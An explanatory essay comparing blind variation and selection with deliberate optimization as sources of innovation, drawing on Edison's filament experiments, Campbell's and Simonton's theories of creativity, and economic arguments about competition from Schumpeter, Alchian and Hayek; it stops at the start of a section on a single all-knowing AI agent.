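# Blind variation and selection versus deliberate optimization as sources of innovation

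## What separates blind variation from deliberate optimization?

Blind variation and selection produces new things by making many attempts, without regard to which will work, and keeping those that do. In deliberate optimization, someone states a goal, predicts how possible designs would perform against it, and builds the one predicted to perform best. Biologists use blind variation and selection to explain how organisms come to fit their surroundings, while engineers routinely use deliberate optimization. Most human invention mixes the two. Philosophers, psychologists and economists have long argued about how much each contributes, including whether science advances by guesswork, whether competing firms find things that a single planner would miss, and, more recently, whether AI systems able to test their own ideas would still need competitors.

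An engineer choosing a steel beam to carry a floor across a six-metre gap can do nearly all the work on paper, without breaking beams to see which ones hold. Suppose the floor puts a load of 10 kilonewtons on each metre of the beam. If the beam rests on a support at each end, the greatest bending moment is the load per metre times the square of the span, divided by eight, or 45 kilonewton-metres. Dividing that by the stress the steel can safely bear, say 165 megapascals, gives a minimum section modulus of about 273 cubic centimetres. The section modulus measures how well the shape of the cross-section resists bending. The engineer picks the lightest beam in the catalogue that meets this minimum, checks how far it will sag, and orders it.

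Thomas Edison's laboratory at Menlo Park had no formula for choosing the filament of an electric lamp, the thin thread that glows when current runs through it. The historian Paul Israel recounts that on the night of 21 October 1879 the staff watched a cotton-thread filament burn for 14½ hours. Charles Batchelor's *Technical Note* of 22 October 1879 lists other carbonized substances that the laboratory tried. By July 1880 the experimental lamps were numbered up to 1260, and Charles Flammer wrote in the notebook that lamp 1260's filament came from the top of a bamboo fan. Some lamps lasted minutes and others many hours, and according to an account at NPS History, the staff learned how good a lamp was only when its test was over. Edison settled on bamboo in December 1880.

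### Variation, selection and retention

A variant is a candidate that can be tried and then kept or discarded, such as an idea, design, program, firm or organism. Variation is the production of variants. Selection is any process that keeps some and drops others according to how they perform, and retention carries the survivors into the next round. Natural selection is the standard example. *Conditions for Evolution by Natural Selection* (Godfrey-Smith, 2007) discusses a formulation with three conditions: members of a species differ in their traits, offspring resemble their parents in those traits more than they resemble unrelated individuals, and different variants leave different numbers of offspring. Retention works through genes in natural selection and worked through notebooks at Menlo Park.

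The psychologist Donald Campbell gave the general pattern its usual name, "blind variation and selective retention", in 1960. Gary Cziko's *Without Miracles* quotes a passage in which Campbell also claimed that all genuine increases in knowledge depend on this process, which goes far beyond the definition.

Selection requires an evaluator, meaning the test, score or judge that determines which variants count as better. For the lamps, it was mainly how many hours a filament burned. For organisms, it is survival and reproduction, with no one judging. *The Blind-Variation and Selective-Retention Theory of Creativity* (Simonton, 2022) separates external tests from internal ones, which a person runs against a mental picture of the world. Internal simulation means testing variants in a model of the world before, or instead of, trying them in the world. The beam formula is a very small example.

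Variants can come from a chemist, a copying error in a gene, or a language model, which is an AI system that is trained on text and can write prose and code. Some recent AI systems evolve programs by combining a language model with an automatic evaluator.

### Three meanings of "blind"

Much of the argument over blind variation is about what "blind" means. The philosopher Maria Kronfeldner (2009), in *Darwinian 'blind' hypothesis formation revisited*, found three meanings in use, and people who switch between them can disagree for decades even when they agree on the facts.

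"Blind" can mean that every variant is equally probable. Mutation is not blind in this sense, because some stretches of the genome mutate faster than others, and ultraviolet light or certain chemicals raise the rate at particular places.

When biologists call variation blind, they mean only that it is undirected, so the chance that a variant appears does not depend on how useful it would be. A loaded die favours one face, but its throws are still undirected because the weighting has no connection with which face wins the game. Systematic search can also be blind. Someone who tries the numbers of a combination lock in order from 000 leaves nothing to chance, but being right does not make a number likelier to come early.

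The philosopher Elliott Sober put the biologists' idea formally. Let m(A→a) be the probability that gene variant A mutates into a, let m(a→A) be the probability of the reverse, and let w stand for fitness. Mutation is directed towards a if

1. m(A→a) > m(a→A), and
2. this inequality holds *because* w(a) > w(A).

A mutation is directed only if its usefulness helps cause it. If radiation happens to make a useful mutation more likely, the inequality in the first line is true, but the mutation is still undirected.

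In 1943 Salvador Luria and Max Delbrück tested whether contact with a virus that kills bacteria causes some of them to become resistant. They grew many small cultures separately, then spread each on a dish with the virus. If contact caused resistance, every dish should have had roughly the same number of survivors. Instead, most had few or none, and a handful had dozens or more. This pattern is expected if resistant mutants arose before the bacteria were exposed to the virus, early in some cultures and late or never in others.

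The remaining meaning is "unjustified," a word Campbell proposed in 1974 after complaints that "blind" was unclear. A variant is unjustified if nobody knows in advance whether it will prove worthwhile. This condition is so easy to meet that even a well-trained chemist's best hunch qualifies, since it may be wrong.

### From no guidance to complete guidance

Kronfeldner places these meanings on a scale of coupling, the extent to which the factors that make a variant useful also influence whether it appears. At zero, the production of variants is independent of selection, and selection alone fits them to their surroundings. At 100 per cent, only useful variants appear, so selection is unnecessary. Kronfeldner interprets the naturalist Jean-Baptiste Lamarck as believing something like this about organisms, which in his theory acquired the features they needed directly by interacting with their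 environment.

Human problem-solving falls between blind variation and deliberate optimization. Kronfeldner's example is the chemist August Kekulé, who proposed that the benzene molecule forms a ring. His knowledge of chemistry and of how benzene behaves made some structures more likely to occur to him than others, and he used the same knowledge to judge the ring, so the factors that produced the idea overlapped with those that selected it. These factors did not determine the answer in advance, because old knowledge may need revising and chance cues also play a part.

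Menlo Park also belongs in between, and further from zero than the usual picture of Edison trying everything in reach suggests. The Thomas A. Edison Papers, a research project at Rutgers University, record that Edison had one of his chemists, Otto Moses, systematically study the scientific literature on carbon, which helped to steer the experiments. The search soon narrowed to grasses and canes because their long, uniform fibres seemed likely to make a sturdy filament. The project's *The Carbon Lamp Filament III* shows that on the day of Batchelor's note about carbonized substances, Edison's mathematician, Francis Upton, was working through calculations with logarithms.

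"Blind" causes confusion because it can cover two different parts of the scale. In the biologists' sense, "undirected", it covers only the point at zero, and everything else counts as guided. In Campbell's later sense, "unjustified", it covers every point below 100 per cent. Kekulé's ring was therefore guided in the biologists' sense and blind in Campbell's. The biologists' sense is more useful for comparing evolution with design because it distinguishes a random guess from an expert's hunch. In that sense, variation is blind when a variant's chance of appearing does not depend on how useful it will prove, and guided when variants are more likely to appear because their producer has reason to think them useful. For culture in general, *Blind and Incremental or Directed and Disruptive* (2021) rejects both extremes, arguing that cultural variation is directed in various ways and that culture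 can still evolve.

### Simonton's measures

Simonton, a psychologist and for decades the best-known defender of Campbell's theory, tries to put numbers on all this. Three quantities describe a single idea in a single person's head, each running from 0 to 1:

- p, the initial probability of the idea. It is 1 if the idea comes at once and near 0 if it comes only after a long delay.
- u, its utility, for instance the share of the requirements that the finished idea turns out to meet.
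- v, the person's prior knowledge of that utility, from ignorance at 0 through an educated guess around 0.5 to full expertise at 1.

Originality is then 1 − p and surprise is 1 − v. Simonton defines the creativity of an idea as

c = (1 − p) u (1 − v)

and its sightedness, the degree to which it comes from knowing the answer already, as

s = p u v.

An idea that was unlikely to occur to its author (p = 0.1), works well (u = 0.9) and started as an informed hunch (v = 0.5) has a creativity of 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.5 = 0.405 and a sightedness of 0.1 × 0.9 × 0.5 = 0.045. Because the terms are multiplied, an idea that is useless or wholly expected has zero creativity, however original it may be.

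| Kind of idea | p | u | v | Creativity c | Sightedness s |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Routine answer by an expert | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Known dud that an expert never considers | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Lucky guess | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Useful idea, half expected | 0.5 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| The worked example | 0.1 | 0.9 | 0.5 | 0.41 | 0.045 |
| Pure serendipity | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |

A modern chemist does not use phlogiston, the fire-substance of eighteenth-century theory, to explain a reaction, because she knows the idea does not work. Yet s is zero for a known dud like this, because the formula multiplies by utility and a dud has none. So s measures how far one successful idea was a foregone conclusion, but not how well informed a whole search is. Much of what an expert contributes to a search is ruling out bad options, which s does not capture.

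Simonton treats blindness as a matter of degree, rising as v falls towards zero, and objects to Kronfeldner's view that a variant is either undirected or not. Simonton argues that an idea can be guided and blind at once, like the half-expected idea in the table, which is equally creative and sighted. But Simonton's v measures what a person knows about an idea's worth, whereas Kronfeldner's coupling is whether that worth influences which ideas turn up. A cook who knows exactly which of ten recipes is best but draws one from a hat has a high v and no coupling. Simonton would call that cook irrational, and in sensible people knowledge and coupling mostly occur together, so the disagreement is smaller than it sounds.

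The formulas are definitions, not empirical findings. Simonton concedes that the need for blind variation follows from defining creativity to include surprise. He also concedes that this can make the theory look like a tautology, and that anyone who rejects the definition can reject the theory too.

The degree of ignorance about which variant will work also varies. According to Simonton, when James Watson used molecular models to see how the four bases of DNA pair up, he knew that one of four combinations had to fit, so each began with about a one-in-four chance. A palaeontologist who opens a new site has no assurance that it holds any fossils of human ancestors, but knows what finding one would mean. Under deep uncertainty, people cannot even list the possible outcomes, or their probabilities, with confidence. For example, nobody in 1879 could have listed the machines that households would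 one day plug into Edison's wires.

### Guidance, parallelism and independence

People often argue about innovation as a contest between a market and a planner. The phrase runs together three questions that have separate answers.

Searches differ in how guided their variants are, from not at all to completely, and in how many attempts run at once. Kronfeldner notes that in nature many organisms serve as simultaneous trials, whereas a person usually tries one idea at a time and moves to the next if it fails. Both guided and unguided searches can run in series or in parallel. A burglar who tries every number on a lock searches blindly and in series, while a drug company that screens a thousand carefully chosen compounds in one afternoon searches with guidance and in parallel.

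Attempts are independent when different models, knowledge or judgments produced them, so that they do not share their errors. A shared error is a mistake or blind spot common to all the attempts that rest on one assumption. Running more attempts does not by itself make them independent. Batchelor's list and the later search through grasses and canes covered hundreds of different filaments, but all of them rested on the assumption that a filament should be made of carbon. Testing more plant fibres would not have led to tungsten, whose filaments were brighter for the same current and drove carbon out of general use early in the twentieth century. Independent attempts do not have to run at the same time, since two chemists with different theories can take turns at the same bench.

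Four familiar cases come out differently on the three questions.

| Case | How guided are the variants? | How many attempts at once? | Independent judgments behind them? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Natural selection | Not at all, in the standard account | Very many | No judgments of any kind; mutations arise separately |
| Rival start-ups | Partly, by what each founder believes | Many | Yes, so far as founders and backers think differently |
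| One laboratory testing many compounds | Partly, often strongly, by shared chemical knowledge | Many | Few; one team chooses the compounds and the test |
| One engineer calculating a design | Very strongly, by a tested theory | Usually one | No; one person applies one model |

The laboratory resembles a market in its number of attempts, but a planner in the number of separate judgments behind them. The same can happen with start-ups. Fifty founders who have read the same forecast and pitched to the same few investors may all be relying on the same judgment. Similarly, a second engineer who checks the beam with the same formula will catch an arithmetic error, but not an error in the formula.

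## Is all discovery built on blind trial and error?

An engineer who sizes a beam on paper makes no blind trials. But according to Donald Campbell's theory, whoever discovered the beam formula had to make them, because that person could not have known in advance that it would prove right. Campbell believed the same explanation applies whenever knowledge seems to replace guessing.

### Campbell's argument

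Campbell published the argument in 1960 and developed it in 1974. His last essay, which Evolution and Cognition (1997) printed after his death, repeats the core of it. He starts from the distance between a modern physicist and some virus-like ancestor. An enormous amount of knowledge about the world accumulated along the way, and at no point in the family tree did anyone hand it over ready-made. In steps, his explanation runs as follows:

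1. A real gain in knowledge goes beyond anything the searcher could have deduced from what it already knew.
2. Foresight can only use knowledge that the searcher already has.
3. So where a gain is real, foresight did not pick out the successful trial. The successes began as blindly as the failures, and the environment made the difference.
4. Much searching is plainly not blind, because eyes, habits and theories guide it. But each of these guides is itself a gain in knowledge, so steps 1 to 3 apply to it too.
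5. A search that uses such a guide still contains blind variation and selection at some level, which replaces moving about in the world, or living and dying in it.
6. Every gain in knowledge therefore rests on blind variation and selective retention.

Steps 1 to 3 respond to a puzzle in Plato's *Meno*, which Kronfeldner also discusses. The puzzle is that people cannot search for what they already know, and if they do not know it, they cannot tell what to search for. Campbell's answer is to search without knowing and judge each trial by its result.

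Step 4 is a claim about history that nobody could check case by case, and Principia Cybernetica Web's *The Principle of Blind Variation* presents it as a postulate. Its main support is that the alternatives are weak. One alternative is that teachers or the environment transmit knowledge to a passive learner. In *The Development and Functioning of Thought*, a chapter of his *Without Miracles*, Gary Cziko discusses a child who calls a butterfly a bird and whose father corrects him. The child learns from the correction that he made a mistake, but not what makes the animal a butterfly. It could be the yellow colour, the sipping of nectar, or that it is morning and he has only seen birds in the afternoon. He has to guess, and later corrections eliminate the bad guesses. Another alternative is that the knowledge is innate, but then the species must have acquired it somehow, and natural selection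 is the obvious way.

The philosopher of science Karl Popper held a similar view. He rejected what he called the bucket theory of the mind, the view that knowledge accumulates by itself as observations come in. He argued that scientists instead make conjectures and then try to refute them. Principia Cybernetica Web's *Evolutionary Epistemology* connects this with Popper's demand that scientific theories be falsifiable, since a theory that no observation could contradict cannot undergo selection. Popper also recognized that putting a guess into words lets a scientist test it and discard it if it is false, whereas an animal may die from a false belief.

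Neither man claimed to be first. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Evolutionary Epistemology*, Campbell gave the approach that name but refused to be called its founder, because he thought the idea had been appearing for at least a century.

### From groping to science

Steps 4 and 5 depend on what Campbell called vicarious selectors, which are stored knowledge used in place of the environment to reject variants in advance. Campbell arranged these selectors in a nested hierarchy, in which one selector can itself be a variant that another keeps or discards.

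The lowest level of blind trial and error is groping movement, in which the trials are an animal's own movements. The psychologist Wolfgang Köhler placed a barrier between animals and an object they wanted, so that they had to move away from the object to get around the barrier. Chickens rushed about, and the barrier blocked most of their attempts until they happened to reach a spot from which they could see the detour.

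Pleasure and pain save an animal from some of the most harmful trials. Peter Richerson and Robert Boyd, quoted in the preface to Campbell's essay, point out that natural selection has shaped reward and punishment so that learning normally favours useful behaviour. An animal that spits out a bitter berry is still learning by trial and error, but it learns from the taste instead of from being poisoned.

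Senses that work at a distance also replace some exploratory movement. A blind person can use a cane to find the kerb before stepping on it. Bats detect obstacles with echoes, ships with radar, and sighted animals with light. Campbell thought vision was the most important vicarious process.

Thinking replaces actual movements with imagined ones. Köhler's chimpanzees, unlike the chickens, often paused before a problem, then carried out the solution in one continuous run. Köhler attributed this to insight, a sudden reorganization of how the animal sees the scene. But he had no good answer when he asked why the brain should find the right reorganization. Cziko suggests that the brain produces one reorganization after another until it recognizes one that works.

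Language lets people learn from each other's failures without repeating them, and argument leads people to discard more beliefs. Science adds experiments designed to show when an idea is wrong.

### Where a simulation gets its reliability

On this account, internal simulation is selection carried out on a model instead of in the world. An engineer can use the beam formula to reject a beam that is too thin without putting anyone at risk. People can trust the formula because it has been checked against real beams that held or broke under known loads. If the engineer enters a material that behaves quite differently from steel, the formula still produces a number, but those tests are no longer evidence that the number is right.

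Campbell gave two reasons for trusting vision, and they apply to simulations too. First, natural selection would have eliminated eyes that regularly misled their owners in the surroundings where they evolved. Second, the object being seen helps to cause the belief about it. In his radar example, an echo makes it plausible that an aeroplane is there, although a tight flock of birds might give a similar echo. If the operator can explain the pattern by how the radar set works, it is no longer good evidence of anything in the sky.

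In his last essay, Campbell was more cautious about the upper levels of the hierarchy than summaries of his theory suggest. He argued that the world is only one of several things that select beliefs. Sharks and killer whales, he wrote, have similar shapes partly because hydrodynamics helped to select both, but their shapes also depend on hunting at speed and on the ancestral bodies each had to modify. Scientific beliefs likewise have to survive publication, teaching and the need to hold a research community together, and some of these pressures are unrelated to truth or work against it. Campbell noted that his model fits the Appalachian churches his relatives attended just as well as it fits science. He also observed that languages vary, spread and split, but that Portuguese is in no way adapted to Portugal, where Romanian would do equally well with a few extra words for gathering cork.

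So a model's users need to know what selected it, not only that it survived selection. This applies equally to a scientist and to a machine that tests changes to itself.

*The Organization of Knowledge* (2022) also objects that Campbell never explains how one process comes to substitute for another. It argues that the explanation lies in how the substitute regulates an organism's behaviour and internal state, which a history of selection leaves out. For example, knowing that eyes evolved because they were useful does not explain how seeing a cliff edge stops an animal from stepping off it.

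### The case for guided variation

Campbell's critics mostly accept that people make mistakes and have to discard them. They object to the idea that successful trials start out as blind as the failures. The argument is weakest in the move from step 2 to step 3, because foresight may improve the odds of success even when it can't identify which trial will succeed.

Suppose that exactly one of 1,000 compounds cures a disease, and a chemist has good reason to be 90 per cent sure that it belongs to a particular family of 100. Her first pick from the family has a 0.9 per cent chance of success, nine times the chance of a random pick from all 1,000. She could not have deduced the answer, so finding it would be a real gain by Campbell's standard. But her search is blind, as he claims it must be, only within the family, where she has no reason to prefer one compound to another.

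Kronfeldner argues that August Kekulé's use of chemistry to arrive at the benzene ring was typical of creative thinking. Her evidence includes biographical studies by the psychologist Howard Gardner, who found that great innovators usually spent about a decade learning what was already known in their field. She also draws on laboratory work, which Robert Sternberg reviewed in reply to the blind-variation theory, showing that experts usually do better than novices on problems that call for some creativity. These laboratory results would be odd if knowledge had no influence on which ideas occur to people.

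The remaining evidence comes from computer programs. The cognitive scientist Margaret Boden noted that creative programs produce masses of nonsense unless their designers supply considerable specialist knowledge, and the philosopher Paul Thagard reported the same of his own model. Genetic algorithms, which vary and select candidate solutions much as evolution does, can solve problems, but Boden concluded that human thinking does not seem to work like them.

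Accidental discoveries look like better cases for Campbell. Alexander Fleming, for example, was not looking for penicillin when he found it. Kronfeldner replies that Fleming still had to form the idea that the mould was useful, and that what he already knew probably made this idea more likely. Her reply works only if recognizing a lucky find counts as producing a hypothesis. If it counts as selecting one, the mould was a blind variant that Fleming kept because of what he already knew.

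Sternberg also complained that the theory leaves out intention, since people set out to solve a problem and mutations do not. He called the theory a "conventional religious faith" rather than a scientific theory. Simonton answered that blind search needs more determination than other kinds, because the searcher has to persist through many failures.

Liane Gabora argues in *Creative thought as a nonDarwinian evolutionary process* (2005) that creative thought, unlike natural selection, does not work on distinct variants that exist at the same time. Each thought changes the situation in which the person judges the next, and a vague idea gradually becomes definite as the person looks at it from different angles. This is a strong objection to a close analogy with Darwin, but a weaker one to Campbell, whose definition allows trials to come one after another. But if each failure changes what the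 person tries next, the later trials are informed, which supports Kronfeldner.

### Can the theory accommodate guidance?

Defenders of blind variation usually grant that knowledge guides hypotheses, as Popper had by 1974, but they argue that this guidance is compatible with the theory. Kronfeldner rejects three versions of this defence.

The most modest version is only that thinkers need selection, because they never know beforehand which idea is worthwhile. Kronfeldner accepts that this is true but calls it trivial. It rules out a godlike creator who never errs and a learner who passively copies the world, and few people believe in either. It does not explain how Kekulé came to think of a ring. In *Universal Selection Theory*, another chapter of his book, Cziko admits that the theory can be put in a form that is true by definition, like the statement that bachelors are unmarried. He replies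 that it can also take a form that could turn out false, such as Campbell's claim about all genuine increases in knowledge. A single increase with no selection anywhere behind it would refute that claim, though it is hard to see how anyone could establish such a case.

The philosophers Edward Stein and Peter Lipton argued in 1989 that biological evolution has its own kind of guidance. A half-wing makes a full wing possible later and makes an arm in the same place very unlikely. They said that old theories and rules of thumb steer new hypotheses in the same way. Kronfeldner replies that the height of trees helps determine whether a longer neck is useful to a giraffe, but it does not make mutations for longer necks more frequent, and earlier selection among giraffes did not produce the trees. Kekulé's knowledge of chemistry, by contrast, helped him both think of the benzene ring and judge it,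 and that knowledge was itself the product of earlier selection among ideas.

Her answer refutes the claim that thinkers vary their ideas as genes vary. It does not refute step 4, since Kekulé's knowledge of chemistry could still have come from earlier trial and error. Campbell made much the same point in 1974, and Kronfeldner replied that blindness at a lower level of the hierarchy does not make the forming of hypotheses blind. Both can be right, because Campbell was explaining where the guidance came from and Kronfeldner is describing what it does now.

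The boldest defence places blind variation in the unconscious mind. The mathematician Henri Poincaré suggested that the unconscious shuffles ideas blindly and passes only a few combinations on to consciousness. Knowledge might determine which ideas are shuffled, but not how they combine. Simonton built a theory on this suggestion in 1988. Poincaré admitted that he had no evidence for his idea, and later experiments by Colleen Seifert and colleagues counted against it. They varied how long people stayed away from a problem. If the mind shuffles ideas during a break, the length of the break ought to matter, but changing it did not by itself make insight more likely. Insight became considerably more likely when people had first got stuck and then met a chance clue during the break. Kronfeldner concedes that this does not rule out unconscious shuffling.

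### Simonton's retreat

By 2022 Simonton had abandoned much of what the critics attacked and admitted that he had distorted Campbell's theory. He had called it Darwinian, although Campbell's 1960 article did not cite Darwin and Alexander Bain had published a similar theory of invention in 1855, before *On the Origin of Species*. Simonton had equated blind variations with random ones, although Campbell never required them to be random. He had also applied the theory to finished works, such as papers and compositions, whereas Campbell wrote about single trials in thought.

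Simonton still thinks the theory makes predictions. If creators are largely blind to the value of their ideas, they should produce many useless ones, and they should sometimes return to an earlier idea after later ones disappoint. He finds both patterns in Pablo Picasso's sketches for *Guernica*. He accepts that single cases cannot confirm the theory and proposes collecting a large, representative sample of well-documented creative episodes. He says the theory would be false as a general account of exceptional creativity if highly creative people usually got their best idea on the first try.

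This would only be a good test against perfect foresight, which no critic believes in. The chemist with her family of 100 compounds would also fail many times, and she might go back to one she had set aside. Another of Simonton's predictions is more useful. The less creators know about what their ideas are worth, the less the order in which the ideas come should be related to how good they are. If better ideas tend to come earlier, something is guiding the search, and the strength of the tendency would help show how much.

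### The equal-odds rule

Simonton's move from thoughts to finished works produced the best-known evidence in the dispute, the equal-odds rule. If a creator makes T works and H of them are hits, the rule is that

H / T = r,

where r does not depend on T. With r at 0.2, someone who writes 20 papers can expect 4 hits, and someone who writes 100 can expect 20. Applied to a single career, the rule implies that the hit rate does not improve with age or accumulated knowledge. Simonton used to count this in favour of blind variation, since better-informed people ought to hit more often if knowledge guided their ideas.

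Simonton lists several studies that challenged the rule: one by Aaron Kozbelt in 2008, a test on two American songwriters by Richard Hass and Robert Weisberg in 2009, and work by Boris Forthmann and colleagues in 2021. He also concedes that he had confused two claims, that people who produce more have more hits and that the hit rate stays the same however much they produce. The first can be true without the second. If one composer has 8 hits from 20 works and another has 20 from 100, the more productive one has more hits, but the rate has fallen from 40 to 20 per cent. Simonton credits Forthmann and colleagues with proving him wrong. He still expects more attempts to bring more hits, but he no longer thinks the theory requires a constant rate.

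Even a perfectly constant hit rate would be little evidence of how ideas arise. Simonton points out that creators discard many ideas before finishing a work, and that the finished work usually contains several ideas of differing quality. Other people also usually decide what counts as a hit. Kronfeldner, drawing on the psychologist Michael Mumford, adds that data pooled from many different circumstances can look random whatever went on in the creators' heads. A scientist's guesses might also improve with experience while her hit rate stays flat, if she takes on harder problems. For the same reasons, the departures from a constant rate do not refute Campbell.

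### Blindness at the edge of knowledge

If "blind" means only that a new idea may turn out to be wrong, Campbell's thesis is true but not very informative. If it means that useful ideas are no more likely to occur to people than useless ones, the evidence from experts, biographies and experiments is strongly against it. Step 4 remains plausible as a historical claim. It is most convincing for eyes, which natural selection demonstrably shaped, and less convincing for scientific theories, which journals and teachers help to select.

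A narrower, more defensible thesis is that blind trials begin where the searcher's knowledge no longer favours one candidate over another. Simonton now defends something close to this. Expertise can help people reach that point, but beyond it they cannot avoid making mistakes. The chemist's knowledge let her narrow 1,000 compounds to 100 but could not help her choose among those, so she could narrow them further only by testing.

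This version is also partly true by definition, but it has practical consequences, because the more knowledge narrows the field, the less blind trial is needed. If the cure is among the 100 compounds and the chemist tests them one at a time in any order, she needs about 50 tests on average to find it. If a better theory cut the candidates to 10, she would need between 5 and 6.

The edge of existing knowledge is rarely sharp, because old knowledge can improve guesses about new cases to the extent that they resemble the old ones. Nothing guarantees that they will, and guidance can also lead a search away from the answer. The cure the chemist is looking for has a 10 per cent chance of lying outside the family she chose, in which case she could test all 100 compounds without finding it.

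## Why have economists credited competition with innovation?

If the cure lies outside the chemist's family of 100 compounds, a rival with a different theory might still find it. Economists have used situations like this to argue for competition, and their arguments rely on three mechanisms. Competition can use knowledge that nobody could gather in one place, give people a reason to try, and let them act on judgments that no single authority would fund.

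### Prizes and creative destruction

The Austrian economist Joseph Schumpeter focused on entrepreneurs, whom he defined in *The Creative Response in Economic History* as people who do new things or do familiar things in a new way. They need not be inventors. In *Capitalism, Socialism and Democracy* (1942), he described their job as getting things done, whether that means building early railways or making a success of a particular kind of sausage. He thought this work was hard because it lies outside routine and because other people resist it, by refusing to lend or buy and sometimes by attacking the entrepreneur.

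Economists of Schumpeter's time mostly studied firms that sold similar goods and competed on price. He thought this missed the competition that matters. If more small grocers open in a neighbourhood, each sells less, and they may even raise their prices to survive. The eventual threat to them comes from the department store, the mail-order house or the supermarket. He called this process "creative destruction". An economy that makes perfect use of its resources at every moment can fall behind one that never does, because some of the apparent waste in the second may be necessary for its faster growth.

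People keep trying partly because the prizes are so large. Schumpeter observed that a few winners receive far more than it would have taken to get them to make the effort, while most businessmen get a modest return, nothing, or a loss. They carry on because they see the big prizes and overrate their own chances. Suppose 1,000 founders each stake $1 million and a single winner collects $500 million. As a group they lose half their money, so founders who judged their chances correctly and cared only about money would stay out. On this account, competition produces more attempts than there would be if people judged their chances accurately, and the public gets some of those attempts at the founders' expense.

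In Schumpeter's *The Theory of Economic Development*, which appeared in English in 1934, a successful entrepreneur's profit does not last long, because he shows others what to do and their competition eliminates it. The financial risk falls on whoever provided the capital, so an entrepreneur needs a backer who shares his judgment or is at least willing to bet on it.

### Survival without understanding

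Prizes would do little good if they went to the wrong firms. Armen Alchian argued in *Uncertainty, Evolution, and Economic Theory* (1950) that competition can pick out workable business practices even if nobody in business knows what they are. *One analogy can hide another* (2009), a study of his early career, traces his interest in uncertainty to military systems analysis at the RAND Corporation, an American research organization.

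Textbooks assumed that firms maximize profit. Alchian argued that under uncertainty, this goal does not tell a manager which plan to choose, because each plan has a range of possible profits and the ranges overlap. One plan may have a higher average profit than another but a greater risk of ruin. Competition still selects firms by the profits they actually make, whatever their reasons for acting as they did. Profitable firms survive, and firms that keep making losses disappear. The survivors only have to do better than their actual rivals, even if every firm falls well short of what it could have achieved.

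Alchian imagined thousands of travellers leaving Chicago on roads they picked at random, only one of which has petrol stations. Soon the only cars still moving are on that road, and an observer might credit their drivers with foresight. If the petrol supplies move to another road, the pattern of traffic changes even though no driver has changed course.

The same reasoning applies to wages. Suppose wages rise and every employer says in a survey that he has not adjusted his workforce. Firms that already happened to use less labour per unit of capital now have lower costs than the others, so more of them survive. The average firm then uses less labour per unit of capital, even though no firm decided to change.

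This is blind variation in the biologists' sense, and Alchian meant it as an extreme case to which he could then add foresight. Real firms imperfectly copy whatever successful firms appear to have in common, and some of their mistakes turn out to be improvements.

Alchian said little about what firms copy. In *An Evolutionary Theory of Economic Change*, Richard Nelson and Sidney Winter (1982) argued that they copy routines, the regular ways in which an organization makes things, sets prices or restocks its shelves. They compared routines with personal skills, which are largely tacit, meaning that people can exercise them without being able to explain them fully. Their chapter *Skills* cites a written description of how to land an aeroplane. A reader could memorize it in a few minutes but would probably still be unable to land.

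Much of a routine is tacit, so copying it produces variation. A firm that opens a second plant can use the first as a template, but some workers teach badly and others would rather not reveal their shortcuts. A rival has no template, so its version is likely to differ more. According to Nelson and Winter, an imitator with very few clues is practically an innovator, except that it knows the problem can be solved. Selection works through profits and losses. A firm with a profitable routine can expand it, while a firm whose routine keeps losing money eventually has to find another or shrink.

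Some firms employ operations researchers, who build mathematical models to calculate the best policy. Nelson and Winter regarded this kind of deliberate optimization as one more routine, like a particular process for making steel. The policy that is best in the model may do worse in the market than the one it replaces, so competition can test the planners' models as well as the products.

### Knowledge that stays scattered

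In *The Use of Knowledge in Society*, the economist Friedrich Hayek (1945), another Austrian, asked what a central planner would have to know. He accepted that if one mind had all the relevant information, finding the best use of resources would be a problem of pure logic. But much of that information is what he called knowledge of the particular circumstances of time and place. For example, a shipper knows which steamer is about to sail half empty, and an estate agent knows about opportunities that will be gone next week. Statistics cannot convey this knowledge to a central office, because compiling them means lumping together items that differ in location, quality and other details that may affect the decision.

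Prices let people act on what they know without having to share all of it. If a tin mine closes or someone finds a new use for tin, the price rises. Manufacturers then use less tin or switch to substitutes, and producers of the substitutes adjust in turn. Hardly any of them need to know why tin became scarce.

Hayek allowed that a well-chosen body of experts might be best placed to command scientific knowledge, though somebody would still have to choose the experts. His argument about local knowledge, such as knowing which steamers are sailing half-empty, therefore does not automatically extend to developing a new drug or engine.

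In his 1968 lecture *Competition as a Discovery Procedure*, Hayek went further and argued that competition also reveals facts that nobody would otherwise have known or used, including which goods are worth making at all. His argument depends on people's ignorance. He conceded that if anyone really knew everything that economic theory takes as given, competition would be a highly wasteful way of adjusting to those facts, just as it would be absurd to hold a sporting contest if everyone knew who would win. He also granted that an economy could produce more if all the knowledge that people have or could acquire were available at one point and could be entered into a computer. But he thought it unfair to judge markets by a standard that no known method could meet, and compared them instead with economies in which the authorities decide who may produce a good.

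Hayek also admitted that the theory is hard to test. When nobody knows the facts beforehand, nobody can tell how many of the discoverable facts competition found. An experimenter could hide known facts from the competitors, but Hayek doubted that the result would be worth the effort. He seems to have dismissed the idea too quickly, since hiding a known answer is a good way to compare two methods of search. He compared whole societies instead, and thought that those that used competition had clearly done better. Such comparisons are weak evidence about competition alone, because countries like the United States and the Soviet Union differed in many other ways.

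In this lecture Hayek expressly set aside the role of competition in technological progress. His argument is mainly about how people adapt to change with techniques they already have. Applying it to invention requires the further claim that inventors also need local knowledge, such as what annoys customers about the products they own.

### Judgments that no authority would share

Alchian pointed out that under uncertainty people's opinions differ even when they rest on the best available evidence. Their decisions may therefore look random as a group, although nobody is choosing at random, and even perfect communication would not make everyone choose the same project. Hayek argued in his lecture that new ways of doing things spread when a few people are free to try them and others then have to imitate the successes. If the majority can prevent the few from experimenting, those new ways are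 never discovered.

The number of independent judgments can make a large difference to an unusual idea. Suppose any one backer has a 5 per cent chance of liking it. If a single authority controls all the money, the idea has a 5 per cent chance of getting any. If there are 100 backers who judge independently, the chance that at least one says yes is

1 − 0.95¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.994.

If all 100 rely on the same forecast, the chance falls back to 5 per cent.

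The calculation also applies to bad ideas, which will nearly always find a backer too. Differing judgments are therefore useful only if something later eliminates the failures at a tolerable cost. A single authority could also fund several approaches at once, and Nelson worked out when it should, but it would still choose them using one set of judgments.

### One agent that knew what everyone knows

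If one agent could gather everything anyone now knows and needed no reward for working hard, the argument from incentives would no longer apply. The agent would not need a spectacular prize to motivate it, and it would have no reason to protect an old product from a better one.

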